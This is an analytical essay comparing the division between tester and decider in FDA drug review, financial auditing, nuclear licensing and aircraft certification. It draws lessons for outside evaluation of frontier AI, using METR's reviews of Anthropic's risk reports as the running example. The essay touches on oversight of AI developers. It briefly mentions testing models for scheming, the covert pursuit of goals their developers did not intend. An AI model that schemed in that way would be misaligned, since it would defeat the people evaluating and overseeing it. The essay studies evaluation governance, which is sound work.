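# Precedents for separating testing from decision authority in regulated industries, and what they offer frontier AI evaluation

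## Tester, decider, standard and verdict

When an outside expert reports a worrying result about a product, someone else usually decides whether it matters. In the United States, a panel of outside doctors and scientists can vote against a new medicine, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can still approve it. Auditors who find a company's books unreliable can say so publicly, but they cannot close the company down. Nuclear power and civil aviation have their own ways of separating checking from deciding. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have recently begun to admit outside testers, but nobody has settled how much those testers' findings should count.

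One disagreement of this kind became public in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the maker of the Claude models assessed the dangers of its own systems. The section covered automated research and development (R&D), meaning AI models doing researchers' work, especially building better AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a capability level that Anthropic had chosen itself. METR could publish that opinion but could not require Anthropic to act on it. Anthropic had set the threshold and built the models, and it kept the decision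 about what to do with them.

### The parts of a divided judgment

Every arrangement of this kind has a tester, a decider, a standard and a verdict. The tester produces or independently checks the evidence about a product's safety or a company's claims. The decider has the authority to act on that evidence by approving, refusing, releasing or stopping. The standard is the written rule or criterion for judging the evidence, and the verdict is the tester's stated conclusion, such as a vote, an opinion or a finding. In the dispute over the July models, METR was the tester and Anthropic was the decider. The standard was Anthropic's early warning threshold, and METR's verdict was that the models had plausibly crossed it.

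The applicant is the party that makes the product and wants to sell or use it, and it often runs the first tests. Drug companies run the clinical trials that the FDA later reviews, and aircraft makers fly their own prototypes. According to StandardsPortal, a website about product standards, such first-party testing is common in manufacturing firms and can support a later assessment by a buyer or an independent body. An applicant that runs its own trials does part of a tester's work, but it cannot provide an independent check because it gains from the sale.

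Testing and deciding remain different acts even when one organization does both. StandardsPortal reproduces the international definition of testing, which is determining one or more characteristics of an object by a specified procedure. A test yields a measurement, such as the load at which a wing spar bends, and someone still has to compare it with a requirement. NIST, the US government's institute for measurement and standards, groups testing, inspection and audit under "determination" and lists attestation, the formal statement that a product meets its requirements, separately. ISO (2012), the international standards organization, lists evaluation, review and the certification decision as separate steps in ISO/IEC 17065, its standard for bodies that certify products, and bars people who took part in the evaluation from making the decision. European Accreditation's *Participation of clients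 in the committees in charge of decision* deals with a certifier that had put its own clients on the deciding committee, and cites another clause of the standard that bars a separate company's staff from decisions on products that company makes.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the best, while *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) used a looser definition that also considered whether a model differed from others in scale, design or abilities. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of risk to safeguards and release decisions, and a threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the framework requires action. For instance, a framework might require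 tighter security once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer is usually both applicant and decider, because it makes the model and decides whether to release it, normally under a framework it wrote. Anthropic accepts as much in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models from inside the company. The announcement says the safety of the models "remains our responsibility."

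### Six questions for comparing arrangements

Whoever chooses the tester can pick a lenient one, and often also sets the fee, the scope and the access. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that developers have to give up some control over all of these if scrutiny is to be independent, and that control over access amounts to a veto over the whole exercise. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report show how much access can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. To review the section on automated R&D, METR had a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

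The August report opens with the changes Anthropic had made to its own framework since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI R&D and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold as knowledge improves can be sensible, but the company that has to meet the standard is also the one that changes it, and testers have to measure models against whatever version is current.

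A verdict may be a committee's yes-or-no vote, an auditor's choice from a few standard opinions, or a reviewer's forty-page report. It is easier to attach automatic consequences to a short verdict, whereas a long one lets the decider choose which parts to act on. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February report reached a conclusion that a yes-or-no vote could not have expressed. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The report relied on a survey of model use that METR considered uninformative, partly because of its sample size, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model after release. A developer could read this verdict as a pass and a critic could read it as a failure, both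 with some justification.

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that evaluation results should feed into risk assessments that "inform (or bind)" decisions about training and release. A binding verdict can stop a product, while one that only informs may have no effect. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend), warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. Shevlane and colleagues mentioned approval by an outside auditor or regulator only as something a mature system could require.

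A duty to answer the verdict is a middle option between a binding verdict and one that merely informs the decider. The decider may disagree but has to give its reasons, preferably in writing and by a set date. Deciders sometimes respond without much pressure. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text of the February report in line with METR's criticism, and it published its original review together with an updated one written in anticipation of the changes.

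Outsiders can tell that a decider has dismissed a warning only if they know about the warning. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove passages, though Anthropic removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

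The table gives short answers for the four older industries as they work in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the accounts of listed companies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs.

| Industry and tester | Who chooses the tester | Who writes the standard | Form of the verdict | What it triggers | Must the decider answer? | Who sees it |
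|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review: outside advisory committee | The FDA | Congress and the FDA | Discussion and usually a vote | Nothing automatic | The FDA records reasons for its decision but need not follow the vote | Mostly public |
| Financial audit: accounting firm | The company's audit committee | Standards boards under SEC oversight | One of a few set opinions | Accounts with an adverse opinion fail SEC filing rules | The company has to correct the accounts to meet those rules | Public |
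| Nuclear licensing: expert committee and design checkers | The NRC for the committee, the applicant for its design checkers | The NRC | Advisory letter, or a finding on each criterion | The letter informs the decision; an unmet criterion can bar operation | NRC staff normally reply to the letter | Mostly public |
| Aircraft certification: maker's employees acting for the FAA | The maker, with FAA approval | The FAA | Finding that the design meets a rule | Counts toward approval of the design | No, though the FAA may check the finding itself | Mainly the FAA and the maker |

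The applicant helps choose at least some of the testers in three of these four industries, but it does not make the final decision on the standard in any of the four.

### Why divide the work, and what it costs

Outside testers are useful because agencies and boards cannot employ every specialist they need, and because people new to a product tend to see it afresh. Brundage and colleagues worry about groupthink in close teams. They report that tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that do this sort of testing, so they have an interest in seeing more of it, but the fixes are evidence of its value whoever reports them. Shevlane and colleagues insist that nothing can replace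 a developer's internal tests, because its researchers know the design and have deeper access to the model. That seems to me a reason to have both insiders and outsiders test the model.

A company with a launch date also has reasons to find its product safe. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Anderljung and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which concealed data on the harm their products did for about fifty years. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the firm they evaluate. It says it needs outside evaluators because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, and they can examine the material and report their conclusions.

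Dividing the work also helps keep facts separate from value judgments. Cardiologists can estimate how many patients a drug will save and how many it will harm, but they have no special standing to judge whether the benefit justifies the harm, which depends on how much weight one gives to each. An official who makes that judgment has to defend it before legislators and courts, while a panel that meets for a day does not. In practice the separation is incomplete, because a panel that votes on whether benefits outweigh risks has already done some of the weighing. The argument is also weaker when a private company decides, because it answers mainly to its owners and customers. Brundage and colleagues would leave the testing of AI to private auditors but have governments set baseline standards, supervise the auditors and provide democratic accountability.

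The drawback of using a second party is the time it needs. Anderljung and colleagues note that new drugs and aircraft designs can go through several years of tests, while GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had six months of evaluation before release. METR's verdict on the July 15 models appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks later, and Brundage and colleagues think that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. However, Anderljung and colleagues partly attribute the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to a certification process that was rushed because Boeing was competing for deliveries.

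Dividing authority can also make it unclear who is to blame for a failure. The tester can say that it only gave advice, and the decider can say that it relied on the experts. Financial auditors have long faced a related problem, the "expectations gap" between the guarantee against fraud that much of the public takes an audit to be and the more modest task that auditors accept. The auditors of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, failed to uncover and report its fraud, and Anderljung and colleagues cite the case as a warning that badly designed scrutiny can create a false sense of security. A duty to give written reasons offers some protection, since a decider who has explained why it set a verdict aside cannot easily blame the tester.

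## Advisory votes on drugs and the FDA's power to overrule them

An advisory committee votes late in the FDA's review of a drug, after the agency's own scientists have gone through the maker's data. The FDA approves many drugs without convening a committee.

### From the sponsor's trials to the official's decision

The company behind a drug, which the FDA calls the sponsor, designs, pays for and runs the clinical trials. It then files an application containing individual patient records and its own analysis. FDA doctors and statisticians redo much of that analysis. They rerun the main comparisons, check what happened to patients who dropped out, and test whether a favourable result holds under a different statistical method. Fees from drug companies pay for much of this work, but the reviewers answer to the agency.

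Before an advisory committee meets, FDA staff publish their own view of the evidence. In June 2026, two days before a panel took up Moderna's flu vaccine, agency scientists pointed out shortcomings in the company's data (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*). At the meeting, the sponsor and the staff give presentations, and members of the public can usually speak. The panel then discusses questions the FDA has written, often ending with a vote. Peter Stein, who directed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, saw voting largely as a way to draw out members' views. Pink Sheet's *Adcomm Reform* reported that his review divisions could choose a discussion without a vote.

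The drug-approval section of the U.S. Code (21 U.S.C. § 355, 2020) calls for these panels to include experts in judging drug safety and effectiveness, at least two specialists in the disease concerned, and one representative each for consumers and for drug makers not directly affected. It bars full-time federal employees who administer the drug laws from voting. Permanent members generally serve for several years, and the FDA adds temporary voting members with relevant expertise for particular meetings (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*).

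After the meeting, an FDA official, often the head of a review division or someone more senior, approves or refuses the drug. Under 21 CFR 14.5, reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, a committee reviews the issues and provides "advice and recommendations" to the Commissioner, the FDA's head. The Commissioner has "sole discretion" over what the agency then does and what policy it states.

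In section 355(n), Congress gave the responsible official 90 days after a panel's recommendation to review it and notify the affected parties of the final decision, or of the reasons for not having reached one. The official must also document each final decision and its rationale, which leaves a written record for anyone who later challenges the decision. But the subsection does not require the official to answer the panel's arguments or explain why the majority was wrong. British nuclear operators, by contrast, must tell their regulator when they reject their safety committee's advice.

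Under a separate provision, when the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish the file behind the approval within 30 days. The file includes a summary of disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them, and a separate review by any senior official who disagreed with that summary.

Under section 355(s), before the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either refer the drug to an advisory committee or summarise its reasons for not doing so in the action letter, which tells the sponsor the outcome. If the FDA refuses a new drug without consulting a committee, the section does not require the agency to explain why it did not consult one.

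### How often the FDA follows the vote

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared the recommendations from 376 voting meetings held from 2008 through 2015 with the FDA's final decisions. The two differed in 22% of cases. In three-quarters of those, the FDA was stricter, turning down something the committee had favoured. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided, and on safety actions than on new approvals. Zhang and colleagues found no association between disagreement and media coverage, statements by public speakers or members' conflicts of interest.

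In the later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), Daval, Teng and colleagues collected the FDA's minutes of 409 meetings of its human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and traced the agency's later actions through its announcements, drug labels and approval database. They excluded meetings without a relevant vote, tied votes, votes that a later vote replaced and a few actions they could not classify, which left 298 meetings. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 of them, or 88%. The rate was almost the same for first approvals, new uses of existing drugs and safety actions.

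For first approvals, Daval and colleagues took the measurement twice, one year after each vote and again on November 30, 2022:

| Committee's vote | Approved within one year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The finding that the FDA followed 97% of positive votes but only 67% of negative ones comes from the second column. It seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found the agency stricter than its advisers. The difference comes mostly from the length of the follow-up, which Zhang and colleagues limited to one year. At one year, Daval and colleagues' figures show 22 drugs still unapproved after a positive vote and 8 approved after a negative one, so the FDA was the stricter party in 73% of disagreements, close to the earlier study's 75%. By late 2022, the FDA had approved most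 of the 22, and it had approved 20 drugs despite a negative vote.

Neither measurement shows exactly how often the FDA overruled its panels. A drug without approval a year after a positive vote may only be waiting for a factory inspection. A drug approved after a negative vote may have had new trial results. For the drugs that the FDA approved, the median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, which is long enough to run another study. Daval and colleagues also counted a meeting as positive if the committee supported approval for any use, and they could not systematically check whether the FDA had approved the same use that the committee supported.

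Advisers voted that the FDA should delay approving the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results came in, but the agency approved both without waiting. Advisers also voted to defer a decision on a new breast cancer use of pembrolizumab, another cancer drug. The FDA waited for those results but did not call the panel back to discuss them. Only eight drugs in the whole period went to a second vote on initial approval. Six of them had failed the first vote and passed the second, and the FDA approved all eight.

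### Agreement and influence

The committees' votes and the FDA's decisions could agree often even if the votes had no effect, so the 88% figure does not measure the committees' power. Some agreement would occur by chance because both are usually favourable. Among the 207 first-approval votes in the 2022 comparison, 71% were positive, and the FDA eventually approved 78% of the drugs. If votes and decisions were unrelated, they would still match about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 for matching approvals, plus 0.29 × 0.22 for matching refusals).

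The rest of the agreement has several possible explanations. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency or accurately predict what it was already going to do, or that the FDA may organise committees in a way that favours the decision it wants. Shared evidence would also produce agreement, since the panel and the FDA's reviewers look at the same trials and the panel reads the reviewers' critique before it votes. In July 2025, a panel voted 10 to 1 that the sponsors of the antipsychotic Rexulti had not established its efficacy for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the FDA rejected the application that September. The FDA may have deferred to the panel, or both may have recognised that the data were weak.

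Measuring the influence of a panel's vote requires knowing what the FDA would have decided without it. Reviewers could record a provisional decision before the meeting, and researchers could then see how often it changed afterwards. Without such records, the most informative cases are those in which the panel and the agency's scientists start on opposite sides. In July 2026, a panel backed a melanoma treatment from Replimune despite two earlier rejections and persistent concerns from FDA scientists, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*. An approval after that vote would be better evidence of influence than dozens of cases like Rexulti, although the FDA had new leaders by then, who might have reconsidered anyway.

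*Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year. The unanimous vote might help the vaccine win approval, but it doesn't explain why the FDA agreed to review the application, because the agency had dropped its refusal before the panel met.

### Aducanumab and eteplirsen

In the best-known case of overruling, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on grounds it had not put to its advisers. Biogen's drug is an antibody that clears deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. Biogen ran two large trials of identical design and stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted that neither would succeed. Later that year, Biogen announced that one trial was positive once more data were included. Patients on the high dose had declined about 22% less than those on placebo,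 a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high dose did no better than placebo.

The FDA's clinical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer thought the evidence insufficient. In November 2020, the committee voted on whether that trial alone gave strong evidence of effectiveness. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The committee also voted on whether it was reasonable to treat the trial as the primary evidence, given everything else known about the drug. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

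In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway. It used accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease qualify by changing a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The sponsor must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. For aducanumab, the surrogate was the reduction in amyloid. The agency had not asked the panel to vote on whether less amyloid would probably mean slower decline, and an FDA official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness.

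Three committee members resigned within days, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who called the approval probably the worst in recent American history. Kesselheim also co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so its remarks about how overruling harms the FDA's reputation come partly from a participant, though its counts are based on public minutes.

The vote did not prevent the drug's approval, but few patients ever took it. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. That year a congressional investigation also criticised the FDA's unusually close contacts with Biogen during the review. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.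 The trial might have settled whether the drug worked, but it never finished, so the FDA never had to rule on the question.

Lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, later slowed decline in a large trial, and in 2023 an advisory committee voted unanimously that the trial had verified its benefit. This makes the FDA's reliance on amyloid more defensible, but lecanemab is a different drug, and its success does not resolve the contradictory evidence for aducanumab.

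Five years earlier, an FDA official overruled both the agency's advisory panel and its own review team to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The main evidence was a study of twelve patients, whom the sponsor, Sarepta, compared with untreated boys from other records. In April 2016 the panel voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the study did not show the drug to be effective, and the review team also recommended refusal. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, still granted accelerated approval that September, based on a small rise in dystrophin, the muscle protein that these patients lack. A senior reviewer appealed to the Commissioner, Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock.

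### Whether to ask, whom to ask and what to ask

The FDA also decides whether a vote takes place. It must explain any approval it did not refer to a committee, but consultation is otherwise largely voluntary. The rules apply when the Commissioner concludes "as a matter of discretion" that a committee hearing is in the public interest, according to *Scope* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A committee cannot meet on its own initiative, because a designated federal employee must call the meeting or approve it in advance, and must also approve the agenda, according to the eCFR's *Meetings of an advisory committee*.

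The agency has used this discretion to consult committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings on first approvals fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. They also cite an earlier study which found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The 88% agreement rate therefore covers a small and shrinking part of the FDA's work and excludes drugs on which no committee voted.

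It is less clear why the numbers fell. Preparing for meetings takes both the agency and the sponsor a great deal of time, and Daval and colleagues think that the FDA may have become more selective or come to rely more on internal reviews. They doubt that the pandemic explains much, because virtual meetings were easy to arrange. A review of the wider literature, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, draws a more suspicious conclusion from their study, that the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals to escape scrutiny. The study shows that the FDA seldom reconvened its advisers after a negative vote, but the motive is an inference.

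In 2025 the agency's leaders said they wanted fewer panels. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, told a meeting of health care product makers that panels on individual drugs were redundant and "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA", as KFF Health News reported in *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He wanted to spend the time on bigger questions. Califf, by then a former commissioner, found this reasoning hard to follow and argued in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs* that staff benefit from hearing other experts' views before making a final decision. Tidmarsh partly retreated, and he resigned in November.

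The FDA also disagreed with its advisory committees unusually often in 2025, going against their recommendations in three of seven meetings, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement for 2020 to 2024 at 16%. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the increase may reflect a change of attitude but does not establish one. The fall in meetings, from an average of twelve a year between 2021 and 2024 to seven, is harder to attribute to chance.

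From July 2025 until April 30, 2026, no committee discussed a drug application. Consultants quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* blamed leadership turnover, staff shortages and stricter conflict-of-interest rules, and one doubted that two cancer-drug sessions on a single day marked a lasting return. After Commissioner Marty Makary resigned, Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner in May, restored the routine use of committees and sought their views on controversial decisions from Makary's time, as BioCentury reported in *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). The panels did not simply reverse the earlier refusals. The day before the Replimune vote, a panel found that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne patients (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted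 down by FDA panel*).

On September 30 the agency began a nationwide search for new committee members, and FDA (2026) called the committees "a cornerstone" of its regulatory process. Two months later Diamantas was leaving, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that Brenner, a White House policy aide and former FDA device official, would replace him. The swings of 2025 and 2026 followed changes in the agency's leadership, and the discretionary rules would not prevent another.

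The FDA can also influence its committees through their membership. In April 2025 Makary limited the role of drug company employees on the committees, arguing that their presence showed what the FDA announcement called a "cozy relationship" with industry. The policy was meant to make the panels more independent, but one consultant told BioSpace that it might also have cut them off from specialised knowledge. A hiring freeze also kept the agency from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer meeting in May 2025. An insider described the result to BioSpace as "absolute chaos".

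Members can also have interests of their own. Before a July 2026 meeting on peptides, short protein fragments that some pharmacies want to prepare for customers, BioCentury found that seven panel members had ties to peptide businesses. FDA staff had raised the matter internally (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). The panel then voted 8 to 6, with one abstention, to recommend adding two peptides to the list that pharmacies may compound in bulk (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). The vote was close enough that the choice of members could have decided the outcome.

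An agency can also seek outside opinion without using an advisory committee. In the summer of 2025 the FDA held "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics called the panels one-sided. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) reports Daval and Kesselheim's argument that the panels may violate the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs how federal agencies take outside advice. Such panels could give the agency expert support without the safeguards that apply to advisory committees.

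### The case for overruling

The FDA has good reasons for keeping the right to disagree. Its reviewers spend months with individual patient records, and they also see manufacturing data and years of correspondence with the sponsor. Committee members receive a briefing package and usually have a day to hear the case. They can spot a flaw that insiders have stopped noticing, but they are poorly placed to redo the analysis, and a binding vote would give the decision to the less informed group. It would also make the decision final on the day of the meeting. Many approvals after negative votes came years later, when there may have been evidence that the panel never saw.

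The agency is also legally responsible for its decisions and has to defend them in court and before Congress. After aducanumab, nobody called on the committee to account for its vote, and members who objected to the FDA's decision could do little except resign. People who bear no consequences for refusing a drug, or for approving a dangerous one, arguably should not have the final say. However, officials who do face consequences may yield to pressure from patients or companies, and a public vote at least shows when they depart from outside advice.

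Some apparent overruling results from the wording of the panel's question. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of votes on the same regulatory issue varied substantially. A panel might vote on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the evidence supports approval, or whether approval should wait for another trial. A member could think a drug promising and still vote to wait, and the FDA could then approve it without disagreeing with the member about the data. For aducanumab, the panel voted on evidence that the drug slowed decline, and the FDA based its approval on the drug's effect on amyloid. But the FDA wrote those questions, and it could have reconvened the committee to ask about amyloid in the seven months between the vote and the approval.

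## Audit opinions and the consequences that rules attach to them

An auditor judges whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules. Neither the company nor the auditor can change that question, whereas the FDA could choose what to ask its panel about aducanumab. Management prepares the accounts, which consist of a balance sheet, statements of income and cash flow, and explanatory notes. An outside accounting firm examines them and gives an opinion. For American listed companies, the rules are generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, maintains under the SEC's oversight.

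Investors use the audit opinion to decide whether to buy or sell a company's shares, and lenders use it to decide what terms to set or whether to call in loans. Based on the opinion, stock exchanges can remove the company from trading, and the SEC can treat its filings as deficient.

Auditors test only some of the company's records. They watch staff count the stock, write directly to customers to confirm what they owe, and examine management's estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. They aim for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it would matter to a reasonable person relying on the accounts.

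### The four opinions

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies, writes the standards for audit reports. Its standard *AS 3101* allows an auditor to give an unqualified, or clean, opinion if the audit followed the board's standards and the accounts as a whole are fair in all material respects. *AS 3105* covers the alternatives. A qualified opinion means that the accounts are fair except for a named matter, and an adverse opinion means that they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, normally because it could not do enough work to form one.

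Suppose a retailer reports a profit of $100 million before tax and has net assets of $250 million. The auditor discovers that the company has valued some of its stock at more than it can sell it for, and management refuses to correct the figure. Ignoring tax, the opinion might change with the size and spread of the error as follows:

| Stock overvalued by | Where | Effect on the accounts | Likely opinion |
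|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | One warehouse | Profit should be $99 million | Unqualified |
| $15 million | One product line | Profit should be $85 million, but the other figures are sound | Qualified |
| $120 million | Every warehouse | The profit is really a $20 million loss, and almost half the net assets do not exist | Adverse |

Many auditors start by treating about 5% of pre-tax profit as material, but AS 3105 contains no such cut-off. Under the standard, auditors consider the dollar amount, the item's importance to the company, the number of figures affected and the effect on the accounts as a whole. Even the $1 million error could be material if it let the retailer meet the conditions of a loan. Two competent auditors could also disagree about when a qualified opinion should become an adverse one.

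If the retailer had never counted its stock, and the auditor had no other way to check it, the auditor would probably disclaim an opinion. An auditor who believes that the accounts materially depart from GAAP is not allowed to disclaim to avoid saying so. When the client itself significantly restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim, so a company cannot get a clean opinion by keeping the auditor out of the warehouse.

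The PCAOB also controls the wording of audit opinions. A qualified opinion must contain "except" or "exception", because the board considers phrases such as "subject to" too weak. The auditor must give all the substantive reasons for a qualified or adverse opinion and, where practicable, the effect on the figures. The auditor may not soften an adverse opinion by approving individual items.

### What each opinion sets off

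The PCAOB lets auditors choose among four opinions, but the SEC generally accepts only a clean one. According to the SEC staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), accounts with an adverse opinion, a disclaimer or a qualification about GAAP do not meet the filing requirements. The staff presume that accounts departing from GAAP are inaccurate or misleading, even if the footnotes or the auditor's report explain the departure. If the auditor qualifies its opinion because it could not do all the necessary work, the staff treat the required audit as not done. A company can ask for a waiver before filing, but the staff rarely grant one.

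If a company files such accounts, its annual report is substantially deficient and counts as late even if it arrived on time. The company can lose access to the short registration form that lets established companies sell new shares quickly. Late accounts can also put it in breach of stock exchange rules and loan agreements. The auditor has no authority to impose these penalties, but its opinion triggers them.

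Companies therefore have a strong reason to settle disputes before the opinion appears. In the retailer's case, management would probably write down the $15 million and receive a clean opinion. Nearly all large listed companies' published opinions are clean, and readers cannot tell which followed a dispute. The U.S. Code requires the auditor to give the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, any schedule of differences that management left uncorrected, but investors do not normally see it.

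Rules that attach severe, automatic consequences to a verdict also increase the pressure on the person who has to reach it. An auditor who knows that a qualified opinion could cut a client off from the capital markets has a reason to decide that $15 million is not material.

An adverse opinion on a company's controls has a much milder effect. Larger listed companies need an annual audit of their internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as not letting the employee who approves payments also record them. A material weakness is a flaw in these procedures that creates a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncorrected. Any fraud by senior managers is an indicator of a material weakness, even if the sum is small.

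Under AS 2201, the PCAOB standard that the SEC manual cites, an auditor that finds even one material weakness must give an adverse opinion on the company's controls. It cannot give a qualified opinion that calls the controls effective "except for" a particular flaw, or describe them as "adequate". It must identify the weakness and, if management left it out of its own assessment, note the omission in its report.

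The company then files the adverse opinion and continues to operate. Its filing is deficient if it omits a required report on controls, but not if that report is adverse. The staff suggest that the company describe the weakness, its effect and any plans to fix it. The company can still receive a clean opinion on its accounts, because the auditor can do extra checks where the controls are poor. The auditor must also disclose whether the weakness affected its opinion on the accounts.

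This difference in treatment makes sense because management can correct a wrong figure before publishing it, but cannot retroactively repair the controls that were in place at the end of the year. If the SEC rejected every filing with an adverse opinion on controls, investors would also lose access to sound accounts, and auditors would be under more pressure to overlook weaknesses. Under the milder rule, however, a company can report the same weakness year after year without the filing rules forcing it to act.

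Auditors must evaluate whether there is substantial doubt about a client's ability to stay in business (to continue as a "going concern") over the following year. The SEC accepts a clean opinion that includes a warning of such doubt, but the auditor must use the words "substantial doubt" and cannot make the conclusion conditional. The company must also explain its difficulties and present a viable plan for at least the next twelve months. Without one, it may have to value its assets as if it were closing down.

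### Reporting past the client, and leaving it

An auditor who finds evidence of an illegal act may have to tell the government. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out the steps. The auditor first determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it would affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must inform management and make sure the audit committee knows.

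The auditor must then report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects this failure to justify a non-standard opinion or its own resignation. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must either resign or give its report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor who resigns at this stage must still send the SEC its report by the same deadline.

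The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it writes in these reports, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one. The SEC nevertheless receives fewer than ten a year. This may be because the threat works and boards deal with illegal acts before the deadline. It may also be because all three conditions depend on the auditor's judgment, and an auditor who accepts management's promise to fix the problem has no duty to go further.

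A listed company must also publicly disclose within four business days that its auditor has resigned, been dismissed or declined to stand for reappointment, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide to the rules by the law firm Cooley. By contrast, when three advisers resigned over aducanumab, the public learned their reasons because the advisers chose to give them.

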